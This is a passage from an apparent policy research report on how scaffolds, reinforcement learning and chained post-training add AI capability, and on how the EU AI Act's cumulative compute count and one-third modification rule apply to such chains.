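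A scaffold called OpenCode was an exception with two models. With one, it scored 8 to 9 points below the other two scaffolds, apparently because it didn't continue answers that had reached the length limit. With the other, DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, it scored 14 points above the minimal scaffold on the hardest tasks.

Differences in cost were often larger. For one model, the most expensive scaffold cost three to four times as much as the cheapest. In *SWE-Bench Pro V2* (2026), Kimi K3 used 1.3 million tokens per solved task in one scaffold and 2.6 million in another. A cheaper scaffold can therefore be worth using even when it solves no additional tasks, because the user can afford more attempts.

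Other studies report large gaps. *Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness* (2026) cites a public leaderboard on which Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 68% in one scaffold and 34% in another, and GPT-5 scored 46% and 12%. These gaps may partly reflect how well each scaffold fits the test. Liu and Han mention an experiment in which the same scaffold scored 19.1% with a minimal connection to the benchmark and 73.4% with a complete one. So a poor set-up can hide most of a model's ability, while several competent ones bring out about the same amount. A scaffold's measured gain therefore depends heavily on whether it is compared with a bad scaffold or a good simple one.

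Scaffolds can matter more outside coding than they do within it. *Agent Evaluation Reliability* (2026) measured how consistently the same models rank under different scaffolds, on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement. Agreement was 0.85 on CORE-Bench Hard, which tests whether agents can reproduce published research, but only 0.15 on the web-browsing tasks of OnlineMind2Web.

### Whether the gains multiply

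Suppose that three techniques are each worth 5× on the same test. If they work independently, together they are worth 5 × 5 × 5 = 125×, enough to make a model trained with 10^24 FLOP perform like one trained with more than 10^26. The general formula is

combined gain = (gain of A) × (gain of B once A is in place) × (gain of C once A and B are in place).

If techniques A, B and C each give a 5× gain on their own, together they give 125× only if B and C keep their full value when added to the earlier techniques. If B multiplies performance by only 2 on top of A, and C by only 1.5 on top of both, the total is 15×. The gains must also apply to the same test. A browser that gives a 5× gain on factual questions and a calculator that gives a 5× gain on arithmetic don't make a model 25× better at either.

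Davidson and colleagues suspected that the combined gain would fall well below the product of the individual gains, but had too little data to check. One reason to expect this is that techniques often fix the same mistakes. For example, a calculator prevents arithmetic errors that majority voting could otherwise correct, which leaves voting with fewer errors to fix.

Training can also build in what a prompt or scaffold used to supply. Chain-of-thought prompting was useful in 2022 because models tended to answer immediately. Reasoning models write out their working without being asked, so the prompt adds little. Composer 2's training in summarising its own sessions had a similar effect. In a 2025 essay listed on Epoch AI's *AI software progress* page, Anson Ho and Jean-Stanislas Denain expected training to reduce the need for the elaborate prompts that many teams of AI agents then relied on.

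*DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* (2026) describes a model that performs well in many scaffolds, and credits this to training on varied tools and environments. Liu and Han's results are mostly consistent with this. On their larger set of tasks, the model's scores differed by at most about 3 points between scaffolds, but the 14-point gap on the hardest tasks shows that the choice of scaffold still mattered after training.

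A few experiments have added techniques one after another. In METR (2024), OpenAI's post-training of GPT-4 raised its score on a set of agent tasks by 26 percentage points, about as much as moving from GPT-3.5 Turbo to GPT-4. METR then added better prompts, better tools and more inference compute, which had a smaller effect. This fits the idea that gains from different techniques overlap, but METR described its efforts as modest, so a more determined team might have gained more.

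AlphaCode's developers added six techniques, one at a time, to a model with 1 billion parameters. Five changed the fine-tuning, and the last chose which solutions to submit. The share of problems solved went from 6.7% to 6.6%, 7.7%, 6.8%, 10.6%, 12.4% and 12.2%. Two of the techniques produced almost the whole gain, and three made the result slightly worse. Davidson and colleagues estimated that the six together gave a compute-equivalent gain of about 6×, or an average of only 1.35× each. But the developers added the techniques in only one order, so the results don't show how much each would have achieved alone.

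Some comparisons across models also suggest overlap. *From Question Answering to Task Completion* (2026), a survey, found that GPT-4o's reported scores on software repairs ranged from 23.2% to 38.8% depending on the scaffold. For Claude Opus 4 and 4.5 the range was only 73.2% to 77.6%, with the lowest score coming from the older Opus 4. Opus 4.5 scored 76.8% in a scaffold of about 100 lines of code and 77.6% in a far more complex one.

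*Scaffold Effects on GAIA* (Starace, 2026) provides the main evidence against a general trend. It tested five models on general assistant tasks such as browsing the web and reading files. Starace had predicted that scaffolds would matter less for more capable models, but Claude Opus 4.7, the most capable Anthropic model in the study, showed the largest gap between scaffolds on the harder tasks, at 28 points. The gap was 14 points when he counted runs that failed because of a software fault as wrong answers.

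However, Starace switched reasoning off in every model, and the two more successful scaffolds made the model plan before acting. This planning may have replaced the disabled reasoning. If so, the gap between the scaffolds would shrink with reasoning on. The simplest scaffold also had a different browsing tool, which could account for part of the gap. The experiment shows that a strong model can still benefit greatly from a scaffold, but it doesn't test whether the benefits of scaffolds and reasoning overlap.

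Techniques can also reinforce each other. McFadyen and colleagues ran each test with and without telling the model whether its submitted answers were correct. On Humanity's Last Exam, the larger token budget added 8.3 points without this feedback and 15.5 points with it. A model told that its answer is wrong can use more of its budget to try again, whereas one without feedback may stop too early or settle on a wrong answer. On FrontierMath, feedback made little difference to the gain, 11.9 points compared with 11.4.

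Multiplying published gains will therefore probably give far too high a figure for a model that has already had extensive post-training, especially when the techniques address the same weakness. The evidence doesn't provide a better figure, because none of these studies ran the necessary test. For three techniques, that test would need eight versions of a model, one for each combination from none to all three. It would also have to be repeated at several levels of training compute to convert the scores into compute-equivalent gains.

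### What a compute count records

Prompts, scaffolds and larger token budgets add no training compute. A model trained with 9 × 10^24 FLOP stays below the European threshold of 10^25 FLOP no matter how many tools a user gives it or how long it reasons. Davidson and colleagues estimated that fine-tuning one model to use tools added 0.1% to its training compute. The same increase here would raise the total only to 9.009 × 10^24 FLOP.

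The improvement also stays outside the parameters, so a developer who builds on the model doesn't automatically inherit it. Further training can build it into the parameters. In one experiment that Davidson and colleagues describe, models wrote programming puzzles and solutions, a code interpreter checked the solutions, and the researchers fine-tuned the models on the ones that worked. This took about 0.04% of the original training compute and improved the smallest model's programming score by more than a 22-fold increase in training compute would have. DeepSeek likewise trained on the intermediate R1's correct answers.

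Adding inference compute to the training total would not solve the problem. A model with 100 billion active parameters uses about 2 × 10^11 FLOP per token, so a 50-million-token attempt takes only about 10^19 FLOP, a millionth of the European threshold. Pistillo and Villalobos therefore propose converting extra inference into the training compute it replaces. The conversion rate is hard to choose because the benefit of extra tokens varies by task. Using 20 times as many tokens made the hacking time horizon measured by AISI about seven times as long, while using 600 times as many hardly changed HealthBench scores.

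## Whether repeated post-training adds ability or only brings it out

A model that solves a problem in one attempt out of fifty can, in a sense, already solve it, and reinforcement learning could raise its score just by making that rare success common. If later training steps only ever do this, the base model limits how far a chain of steps can go, and a regulator could learn most of what it needs by studying the base model. That limit does not apply if later steps add abilities the base model lacked.

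### The pass@k test

Researchers try to tell these cases apart with pass@k, the share of problems that a model solves at least once in k attempts. Pass@1 is the ordinary score. To estimate pass@k for one problem, they draw n attempts, count the correct ones (c), and calculate

pass@k = 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k),

where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b items from a. This is the chance that k attempts picked at random from the n include a correct one.

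Suppose reinforcement learning raises a model's success rate on a problem from 2% to 60% per attempt (pass@1). The chance of at least one success in 256 attempts (pass@256) can hardly improve, because it was already above 99%. If the base model never solves the problem but the trained model sometimes does, the trained model scores higher at every k. So training has probably brought out existing ability if the two models' pass@k curves meet as k grows, and may have added new ability if they stay apart.

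### Evidence that the base model sets the limit

Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025) applied this test to open models from the Qwen2.5 and Llama 3.1 families, with 7 to 32 billion parameters, in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*. With one attempt per problem (k = 1), the versions trained with reinforcement learning beat their base models. The base models overtook them on every mathematics benchmark when k reached the tens or hundreds. On the Minerva benchmark, the 32-billion-parameter base model led by about 9 points at k = 128. Programming and visual reasoning showed the same pattern. In one of the team's own training runs, pass@1 on the training problems rose from 26.1% to 42.5% while pass@256 fell.

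One objection is that a model given hundreds of attempts can hit the right number by luck. Yue and colleagues therefore read the working behind correct answers to the hardest problems the models had solved in GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. The base model had at least one sound solution for 24 of the 25 problems, and the trained model for 23. Lucky guesses are also unlikely in programming, where a solution has to pass a set of tests.

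*What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?* (2026) reports a similar result for a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model. Reinforcement learning corrected its answers to 29 GSM8K problems, but before this training, the model could already solve all 29 within 64 attempts. Much of the early improvement was in formatting, though longer training modestly improved its reasoning.

The training method helps to explain these findings. In GRPO, a common form of reinforcement learning, the model makes a group of attempts at each problem, and each attempt affects the parameters according to its

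advantage = (reward − group average) / (standard deviation of the group's rewards).

Cai, Fang and colleagues (2026) point out in *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* that the model learns nothing from a problem if every attempt fails, because every reward then equals the average. With 16 attempts per problem, a problem the model solves once in 1,000 attempts provides a useful signal only about 1.6% of the time.

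Training can also make a model's answers less varied. Cheng, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning*, compared solutions to 240 questions before and after reinforcement learning on mathematics. The average number of distinct approaches per question fell from 3.24 to 2.66. If an abandoned approach was the only one that worked on a problem, the trained model may no longer solve it.

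### Evidence that training can go further

NVIDIA's ProRL (2025) is a well-known counterexample to the view that post-training only brings out existing ability. According to *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs* (Khatri, Madaan and colleagues, 2025), the ProRL team trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model on a mix of reasoning tasks for about 2,000 steps, using 16,000 GPU-hours, and found solution strategies beyond the base model's abilities. To keep such a long run stable, the team penalised the model for drifting too far, reset it periodically and worked to keep its answers varied. By comparison, one of the programming models that Yue and colleagues tested had trained for 832 steps, on programming problems alone. But a model as small as ProRL's has a lot left to learn, so its result is weaker evidence about a frontier base model.

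Cheng and colleagues found both patterns in the same models. They trained Qwen3-14B-Base and Gemma-3-12B-IT on 48,000 mathematics problems for only 200 steps. Pass@1024, the share of problems solved within 1,024 attempts, fell on most mathematics tests. On BoxNet, a planning task that the Qwen base model rarely solved, training raised the share solved on a single attempt from 3.8% to 9.9% and pass@1024 from 34% to 51%. Adding 5,000 programming problems to the training data reversed the direction of the change in Qwen's pass@1024 on CodeContests, a programming benchmark. Pass@k can therefore improve at large k without long training, and a low starting score seems to help.

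Cursor reported that Composer 2's average and best-of-K scores rose together during reinforcement learning, both on held-out tasks and on CursorBench. The model never trained on the same prompt twice, so it could not have gained by memorising answers to repeated prompts. However, the *Composer 2 Technical Report* gives no value for K where it discusses this result. The value matters because the trained models in Yue and colleagues' experiments also led at small k. *KARL* (2026) reports that, after three rounds of reinforcement learning, a model trained to search for information got a better best result from two attempts than its base model got from sixteen. That is a large gain in reliability, but sixteen attempts are too few to show that the base model couldn't have caught up with more.

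In *Does RL Expand the Capability Boundary of LLM Agents?*, Zhai, Shao and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct to use a search tool on 200 problems, once with reinforcement learning and once by fine-tuning on expert examples. The table shows how many of 100 test questions each version solved at least once in 64 attempts.

| Task | Base model | Fine-tuned on examples | Reinforcement learning |
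|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics, without the tool | 84 | 89 | 84 |
| Questions needing two separate searches | 82 | 85 | 86 |
| Questions where the second search depends on the first | 77 | 73 | 81 |

Zhai and colleagues conclude that reinforcement learning expands what an agent can do when it must chain several steps, but their numbers are too small to support this firmly. On the chained questions, the trained model gained five and lost one, and a split at least that uneven would occur by chance about one time in five. The comparison with fine-tuning is more convincing, since reinforcement learning solved nine chained questions that the fine-tuned model missed, and the reverse happened only once.

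There is good reason to expect more from reinforcement learning on long tasks. Suppose a task needs 20 correct actions in a row, and the base model has a 50% chance of getting each one right. It can often take any single step, but it would complete the whole sequence only about once in a million attempts. If training raised the chance to 90% per action, the model would succeed about 12% of the time.

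Zhu, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *What Does Multi-Turn Reinforcement Learning Really Improve in LLM Agents?*, found that the trained model's individual actions were nearly as plausible under the base model as the base model's own, but that the base model was far less likely to produce the whole sequence. On four kinds of interactive task, the trained models stayed ahead as the number of attempts grew. Their advantage lay in recovering from errors, not in choosing better actions in general. After the researchers inserted a wrong action in a programming task, the trained model went on to complete the task in 38.5% of cases, compared with 22.9% for the base model. From identical points in that task, the trained model did better than the base model only 47% of the time. With few turns allowed, the trained models' advantage shrank and sometimes reversed.

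### What this means for a chain

The studies differ in the length and variety of training, the number of steps in the tasks, and how often the base model succeeded before training. The dispute is also partly about definitions. Cheng and colleagues prove that reinforcement learning can raise pass@k at a given k merely by making rare strategies more common. For example, if training raises the success rate on a problem from 0.01% to 0.5%, pass@1024 rises from about 10% to over 99%, although the base model could in principle already solve the problem. For most practical purposes, training that cuts the number of attempts needed from 10,000 to a few makes a model able to do a task it couldn't do before.

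The limit can also move over a chain of training steps. If one step lifts a success rate from one in 10,000 to one in 100, the next step has regular successes to reinforce. Cai and colleagues tested a method based on this idea. In each of three rounds, they used up to 256 attempts per problem to find problems the model could barely solve or could not solve. They then fine-tuned it on a teacher's worked solutions to 20 such problems and applied reinforcement learning. Across five models with 7 or 8 billion parameters, average pass@256 rose 9.8 points above the starting models, while ordinary reinforcement learning lowered it by 0.5 points.

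The teacher's solutions brought in outside knowledge, so this experiment doesn't show that repeated reinforcement learning would have achieved the same result alone. It does agree with Yue and colleagues' finding that a Qwen model distilled from DeepSeek-R1 beat its own base model by a wide margin at every k they tested. A chain that includes a stronger teacher is therefore not limited to what its base model can do. For chains of reinforcement learning alone, the evidence for such a limit is good in short mathematics problems but much weaker in long tasks with tools, the kind Cursor trained on.

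### Whether the gains flatten

Even if reinforcement learning adds ability, each further step might add less. Khatri and colleagues spent more than 400,000 GPU-hours studying how scores grow with the compute used for reinforcement learning. They found an S-shaped curve:

score = start + (ceiling − start) / (1 + (M / C)^B),

where C is the compute used, M is the compute that achieves half the possible gain, and B sets how steep the curve is. If B is 1, a developer needs 9 times M to get 90% of the possible gain and 99 times M to get 99%. The formula worked well as a forecast. A curve fitted to the first 50,000 GPU-hours of a run on an 8-billion-parameter model closely predicted its scores up to 100,000.

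The ceiling depended on the training method as well as the base model. Using more precise arithmetic in the model's last layer raised the estimated ceiling from 52% to 61% of held-out mathematics problems. Larger batches of problems and longer answers also raised it. ScaleRL, the recipe that combined the team's best choices, had a higher ceiling than several widely used methods. Model size also mattered a great deal, since the larger Llama 4 Scout overtook the 8-billion-parameter model with a sixth of the smaller model's reinforcement learning compute.

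The formula assumes a fixed model and fixed training data. A developer that repeats the same training on the same problems should therefore expect smaller and smaller gains. A developer that changes the data, the method or the model at each step may get a new curve with a higher ceiling. Cursor changed its data and its method between Composer 2 and Composer 2.5.

Later work supports the general shape but suggests the ceiling is harder to predict. *Predictable GRPO* (2026) derives a flattening curve from a simplified model of the training process, and the curve fits the rewards of three language models well. Cheng and colleagues found that the reliability of such forecasts varies with the training data and the subject tested.

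Shen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training*, studied pretraining and reinforcement learning together, using chess models with 5 million to 1 billion parameters. Most of their runs ended before performance leveled off, and each tenfold increase in reinforcement learning compute added about the same number of points. They caution that nobody can reliably estimate a ceiling until a run has come close to it.

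They also found that a model's loss after pretraining predicted its score after reinforcement learning, and that models with longer pretraining improved faster. As total compute grew, the best share to use for reinforcement learning rose, from 5% to 32% for a model with 20 million parameters. But pass@16 stayed nearly flat during reinforcement learning in the larger models, and more pretraining was often the better way to raise it. On hard puzzles, reinforcement learning brought out some correct moves that the model had almost never chosen before, but also reinforced some wrong ones. A weak base model can therefore improve a lot over a chain of post-training steps and still end up behind a stronger one that had fewer steps.

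### When a later stage erases an earlier one

A training step can also undo earlier ones. Training changes the same parameters that store what the model learned before, so learning a new skill may damage an old one, which is called catastrophic forgetting. Lu gives an example from Thinking Machines, an AI company that wanted an assistant that knew its internal documents. The team started with Qwen3-8B, which Alibaba had already trained to follow instructions, and trained it further on the documents.

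| Version of Qwen3-8B | Questions about company documents (%) | Following instructions (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 18 | 85 |
| After training on documents only | 43 | 45 |
| After training on 70% documents and 30% chat | 36 | 79 |
| The 70/30 version after on-policy distillation | 41 | 83 |

Mixing in chat examples prevented most of the damage, but no mixture preserved the original instruction-following score. Restricting training to a small set of added parameters did not solve the problem either, and the model learned less. The team then used the original Qwen3-8B as a teacher for the further-trained model, on chat prompts unrelated to the documents. This restored nearly all of the lost behaviour, and the knowledge score rose as well.

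Lu suggests alternating such repairs with new training to keep a model up to date. The experiment covers only one cycle, so it doesn't show whether small losses would build up over ten. The repair also needs a good earlier version of the model to copy. Some variants give the teacher extra information, such as the solution to a mathematics problem. *Rethinking On-Policy Self-Distillation for Thinking Models* reports that this reduced reasoning models' accuracy by up to 17% in relative terms.

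Reinforcement learning usually causes less forgetting than fine-tuning on examples. Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025) found in *RL's Razor* that the amount of forgetting depends on how far training shifts the model's answers on the new task, and that reinforcement learning tends to find solutions close to the original model. *Retaining by Doing* (2025) attributes most of the benefit to training on the model's own outputs.

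Those outputs have to come from the current version of the model, though. When Lu fine-tuned Qwen3-32B on a fixed set of its own answers, it got worse at following instructions, probably because it drifted from the version that wrote them. Reinforcement learning can cause forgetting too. Cheng and colleagues trained Qwen and Gemma on the same mathematics problems, and on many other tasks one model improved while the other got worse.

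Some developers avoid accumulated damage by restarting from the initial model. *CoScale-RL* (2026) trains a model over several rounds, collecting solutions to harder problems along the way, then trains the initial model afresh in the final round. The final model benefits from the data produced in earlier rounds but inherits none of their parameter changes.

### Many small stages or one large one

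The most useful experiment for compute thresholds would compare many small training stages with one large stage that uses the same total compute. Several studies have made similar comparisons, but not this exact one.

Song, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Training Foundation Models with a Single Algorithm*, trained models with 124 million parameters on general text and worked puzzle solutions, and with reinforcement learning. Some models went through these in separate stages, while others had the different kinds of data mixed together. At equal compute, mixing gave higher accuracy for the largest budgets, and separate stages did for intermediate ones. On puzzles larger than any in training, mixing was better at almost every budget.

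In a second experiment, Song and colleagues tested how well models with 760 million parameters learned programming after mathematics. Models that had seen some general data during their mathematics training started with lower programming scores than the staged model but finished with higher ones. A model's score after one step can therefore be a poor predictor of its score after the next, as NVIDIA also found with Llama-Nemotron Ultra.

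Other comparisons of staged and combined training gave mixed results. In *Unified Audio Intelligence Without Regressing on Text Intelligence* (2026), a 30-billion-parameter model fine-tuned in several stages performed about as well as one fine-tuned in a single stage, except that the single-stage model failed almost completely on long inputs. The comparison wasn't equal, because the staged version used more compute. *Lifted State Hypothesis in Large Language Models* (2026) found that teaching a broad rule first and its exceptions later usually gave higher accuracy than teaching both together, at least when training could change all the parameters. In a preliminary test, however, *SRFT* (2025) found that combining fine-tuning and reinforcement learning in one stage was more efficient than doing one after the other.

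These experiments vary the order and mixture of the data. None changes only the number of stages while keeping the data and total compute the same, and we know of no other published test that does.

Such a test could start with one base model and a fixed budget, such as 10^22 FLOP. One copy would train in a single run, and others would split the budget into 2, 4, 8 or 16 stages. As a control, some of the staged copies would only pause and resume from a complete saved state, which should give the same model as the single run. In the rest, each stage would restart the optimiser and its learning-rate schedule, as happens when a new developer takes over a model. Some of these copies would see the same data mixture at every stage, and others a new subject each time, with and without access to earlier data.

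The researchers would need to measure pass@1 and pass@k, up to several hundred attempts, on the latest subject, earlier subjects and subjects that no stage had covered. They would also need to count the compute used to generate attempts and repair forgotten skills, and repeat the experiment with different random seeds and larger base models. If the 16-stage models matched the single run, a developer could divide the training without losing capability, and each stage could stay below a threshold that the same training would exceed in one run. If the 16-stage models performed much worse, the size of the gap would show how much extra compute a developer needs to reach the same result in small steps.

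## The European Union's cumulative count and one-third rule

Whether a developer gains anything by dividing its training into smaller steps also depends on whether the law counts those steps together. Under the European Union's AI Act, all the steps count toward one total when a single company does all the training. When several companies train the same model in turn, it is much less clear that anyone is responsible for the total.

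### What the Act counts

Article 51 of the AI Act classifies a general-purpose model as posing "systemic risk" if it has high-impact capabilities, meaning capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced models, or if the European Commission designates it as equivalent. Under Article 51(2), a model is presumed to have high-impact capabilities once the "cumulative amount of computation used for its training" exceeds 10^25 FLOP. The Digital Omnibus, a package of amendments that took effect in July 2026, changed other parts of the Act but not this figure, as the consolidated text on the AI Act Service Desk's *Article 51* page shows.

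In Recital 111, part of the Act's explanatory preamble, "cumulative" covers activities "intended to enhance the capabilities of the model prior to deployment", such as pretraining, synthetic data generation and fine-tuning. The Act therefore did not adopt the pretraining-only count that Heim and Koessler recommended in 2024.

The detail comes from guidelines that the European Commission published in July 2025. They don't bind companies, and only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively, but the Commission bases its enforcement on them. The Commission doesn't seem to have revised them since. Mayer Brown's *EU AI Act News* (2026) dates the guidelines to April and July 2026, but it describes the rules in the 2025 text.

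| Computation | Part of the cumulative count? |
|---|---|
| Training that updates the model's parameters | Yes |
| Generating private synthetic data, including samples the developer throws away | Yes |
| Training earlier models whose parameters the new model reuses, by merging or as a starting point | Yes |
| Generating synthetic data that is publicly accessible | No |
| Training a teacher model for distillation | No |
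| Training reward models and other auxiliary models | No |
| Safety tests, and experiments that only taught the staff something | No |

Inherited compute therefore counts, whoever paid for it. A distilled model's total includes its own training and usually the compute its teacher used to generate the answers it learned from, but not the teacher's training. For DeepSeek's 32-billion-parameter Qwen student, this gives roughly 3.5 × 10^24 FLOP, half of what the total would be if it included the training of its teacher, R1. In *The regulation of fine-tuning*, Hacker and Holweg would go further than the Commission, arguing that a model distilled from one above a threshold should be presumed to have the same generality and capabilities unless evidence shows otherwise.

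For a merged model, the Commission counts the compute used to train the combined parameters. It doesn't say whether the compute for an ancestor shared by all the parents counts once or once per parent. In the earlier example of four merged branches, the total is 9 × 10^24 FLOP if the ancestor counts once and 2.4 × 10^25 FLOP if it counts once per parent. Counting it once fits the wording better, since the developer trained those parameters only once.

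Every operation counts equally, whatever its numerical precision, and a company's estimate is allowed to be off by up to 30%. The broad count applies only to the question of systemic risk. For other questions about a model without systemic risk, the Commission counts only the compute that directly contributed to updating the parameters.

### One developer, one life cycle

The Act puts its duties on a model's provider, roughly the company that develops the model and places it on the EU market under its own name. Every provider of a general-purpose model must document it, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data, with some exemptions for open-source models. A provider of a model with systemic risk must also test the model, assess and reduce its risks, report serious incidents and protect it against cyberattacks.

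The Commission considers a model's life cycle to start with its large pretraining run and to include everything the provider later does to it, before or after release. The first section's example has a base model of 8 × 10^24 FLOP and four further rounds of 10^24 each, so the total passes the 10^25 threshold in the third of these rounds. The provider must notify the Commission within two weeks of passing the threshold, or of learning that it will. It must also estimate the total before pretraining begins and keep tracking it for as long as the model exists.

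A single developer therefore gains nothing by dividing its training. Moonshot's two pretraining runs for Kimi K2 and K2.5 also count together on this view. But the Commission's position goes further than Recital 111, which mentions only work "prior to deployment". A provider could use that phrase to argue in court that training after release doesn't count.

The life cycle covers only work by the provider or on its behalf. The Commission applies a different test to a downstream modifier, a company that changes somebody else's model. The Act doesn't specify when a modifier becomes a provider. If every change were enough, even brief fine-tuning would bring the same kind of paperwork as developing the model. The Commission bases its test on the Blue Guide, the EU's handbook on product rules, under which important changes to a product's performance, purpose or type may make it a new product. A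 modifier becomes a provider only if it significantly changes the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk.

### The one-third rule

To show when a change is likely to be significant, the Commission compares two amounts of compute. A modifier should normally regard itself as a provider if

compute used for the modification > ⅓ × training compute of the original model.

The Commission chose a ratio because the compute needed to train on a given amount of data grows with the size of the model. Under a fixed limit, someone could train a small model on a great deal of new data without reaching the limit, while a much lighter change to a large model would exceed it. The Commission also reasoned that an original provider can't foresee how a modification large enough to meet the threshold would change the systemic risk. The guidelines base the one-third fraction on the "expectation" that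 a modification of this size will change the model significantly, not on any experiment.

If a modifier can't reasonably be expected to know how much compute the original model took and can't estimate it, they use a third of the relevant legal threshold instead of a third of the real figure. That is about 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP if the original model has systemic risk and 3.3 × 10^22 if it doesn't. The table shows how much stricter these substitutes would be for two well-known open-weight models.

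| Original model | Its training compute (FLOP) | One third of that | Substitute limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 405B | 3.8 × 10^25 | 1.3 × 10^25 | 3.3 × 10^24 |
| Kimi K2.5 | 5.9 × 10^24 | 2.0 × 10^24 | 3.3 × 10^22 |

If a modifier doesn't know how much compute was used to train the original model, its limit falls about fourfold for Llama and sixtyfold for Kimi, so it has good reason to find out. For most open-weight models, it can work this out from the number of parameters and training tokens, which the developer publishes.

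Under Recital 109, a modifier that crosses the one-third threshold need only document its modification, and its copyright policy and data summary need only cover the data it used. But if the original model had systemic risk, the Commission presumes that the modified model also has high-impact capabilities, and the modifier must notify the Commission and meet the full set of duties for such models.

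NVIDIA used about 5 × 10^23 FLOP to turn Llama into Llama-Nemotron Ultra, roughly a twenty-fifth of what the rule allows, and raised its score on GPQA Diamond by 33 points. Most people would call that a significant change in capability, but it would not have counted as one under the compute criterion. The example is only an illustration, because NVIDIA released the model before the duties began to apply in August 2025.

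### The test the Commission dropped

An earlier draft, the AI Office's *Targeted consultation in preparation of the Commission guidelines to clarify the scope* (2025), contained a test aimed more directly at accumulation. A company that modified a model without systemic risk would have become the provider of a model with systemic risk if

compute of the original + compute of the modification > 10^25 FLOP,

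as long as it knew the first figure or could reasonably be expected to know it. The AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises general-purpose models, explained that otherwise nobody would have assessed the risks. The original provider had no duty to do so, because its own model was below the threshold.

The Commission dropped this test from the final version, where the section on modifiers and systemic risk covers only changes to models that already have systemic risk. In a footnote, the Commission explained why it had raised its threshold for general-purpose models from 10^22 to 10^23 FLOP, but it gave no reason for removing the sum.

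The test still has an effect once a modifier crosses the one-third line and becomes a provider. Article 51(2) then applies to its model as to any other, and the cumulative count includes the inherited parameters. But that count alone can no longer make a modifier a provider.

Suppose a company adds 2 × 10^24 FLOP of training to a model trained with 9 × 10^24. The total is 1.1 × 10^25, so the draft would have given the company the duties for systemic risk. Under the final text, the company probably isn't a provider, because the modification used less than a third of the original model's compute. The original developer's life cycle doesn't include the change either, so perhaps nobody has to assess the resulting model, even though it is above 10^25 FLOP. A single step can produce this outcome only when the original model used between 7.5 × 10^24 and 10^25 FLOP, but a chain of steps can start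 from a model that used much less.

*Defining AI Models and AI Systems* (2026) describes the same weakness in more general terms. It traces the weakness to the Act's failure to define an AI model clearly, and cites work by Holtman and Chin on whether this leaves some modified models unregulated.

The draft was also stricter about ordinary modifications, setting a fixed limit of about 3 × 10^21 FLOP however large the original model was. This limit was a third of the draft's proposed threshold for general-purpose models. artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Providers of General-Purpose AI Models* (2025) stated that April that no publicly available model reached the draft's modification thresholds. That was too confident, since NVIDIA's steps for Ultra used about 150 times the lower threshold.

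### Eight steps of just under a third

The one-third rule works best with one original developer and one modifier. Now suppose that eight companies modify a model in turn, each adding just under a third of the compute in the model it receives. Each step multiplies the total by almost 4/3, and

(4/3)^8 ≈ 10.

The table follows such a chain from a first model of 2 × 10^24 FLOP.

| Step | Added (10^24 FLOP) | Total (10^24 FLOP) | All additions so far, as a share of the first model |
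|---|---|---|---|
| First model | – | 2.0 | – |
| 1 | 0.67 | 2.7 | 33% |
| 2 | 0.89 | 3.6 | 78% |
| 3 | 1.2 | 4.7 | 137% |
| 4 | 1.6 | 6.3 | 216% |
| 5 | 2.1 | 8.4 | 321% |
| 6 | 2.8 | 11.2 | 462% |
| 7 | 3.7 | 15.0 | 649% |
| 8 | 5.0 | 20.0 | 899% |

If the baseline moves with each step, none of the eight companies meets the one-third criterion, although the sixth brings the total past 10^25 FLOP. If the baseline stays at the first model, the second company already meets it, because its own addition is 44% of the first model's compute, without counting the first company's addition.

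Smaller steps would only make the chain longer. With additions of 10%, the total would pass ten times the first model's compute at the twenty-fifth step. Cost is no great obstacle either, since the eighth company would pay about $3.5 million at Heim and Koessler's price for renting chips. Nobody has tested whether its model would be as good as one trained with 2 × 10^25 FLOP in a single run.

The right baseline depends on what "the original model" means for the second company, and the Commission never discusses a series of modifiers. The wording mostly favours a moving baseline. The guidelines refer to an actor that modifies "a general-purpose AI model", and the second company modifies the model it got from the first. The reason for using a ratio also supports a moving baseline, because the compute needed for a modification depends on the size of the model being modified, not on who trained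 it before.

A fixed baseline is defensible. If the first company to modify a model stays below the one-third threshold, it doesn't become a provider, so its change arguably hasn't produced a new model in the legal sense. The original model is then still the latest one with a provider. The Commission also contrasts modifiers with "the original provider", a phrase that fits the first developer much better than a company that never became a provider. A court could accept this argument, particularly if it thought a moving baseline defeated the purpose of the rule.

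But a fixed baseline would not stop every chain, because the criterion applies to the compute used for "the modification", and each company makes a separate one. Eight companies in turn could each add just under a third of the first model's compute and stay below the limit, while the total reached about 3.7 times the original. To catch this, the rule would have to count the combined compute of all modifications since the first model, but the guidelines don't require a company to include compute that others added.

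The moving baseline is therefore the better reading of the current text. On that reading, the compute criterion sets no upper limit for a chain of different companies. The position is different if one company makes all eight changes. The criterion doesn't expressly settle that case, but treating one company's continuous work as eight separate modifications would be odd when the rest of the guidelines treat a provider's work as a whole.

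### What the Commission can still do

The one-third figure doesn't bind the Commission, which calls it an "indicative criterion" and promises a case-by-case assessment. The Commission could therefore find that a modifier below that threshold had changed a model significantly. Companies that split one project among themselves would be obvious candidates for such a finding, since the guidelines already attribute work done on a provider's behalf to that provider.

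The Commission can also designate a model under Article 51(1), on its own initiative or after a warning from the Act's scientific panel of experts. It must conclude that the model's capabilities or impact are equivalent to those of high-impact models, but it needn't show that anyone used 10^25 FLOP. The provider's duties begin when the Commission informs it of the decision, and the provider can ask for a reassessment after six months.

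Since 2 August 2026 the Commission has been able to enforce these rules. It can demand information, test a model, order a provider to reduce risks or withdraw the model, and fine the provider up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

These safeguards offer real protection but work more slowly than a threshold, because the Commission must find a model and gather evidence about it before designating it. The duties also fall on a provider, so the Commission would have to decide which company in a chain is the provider. If it chose the eighth, it would have to show that the eighth modification was significant. The change might be modest compared with the seventh model but enormous compared with the first, so the finding would depend on the choice of baseline even if nobody counted FLOP.

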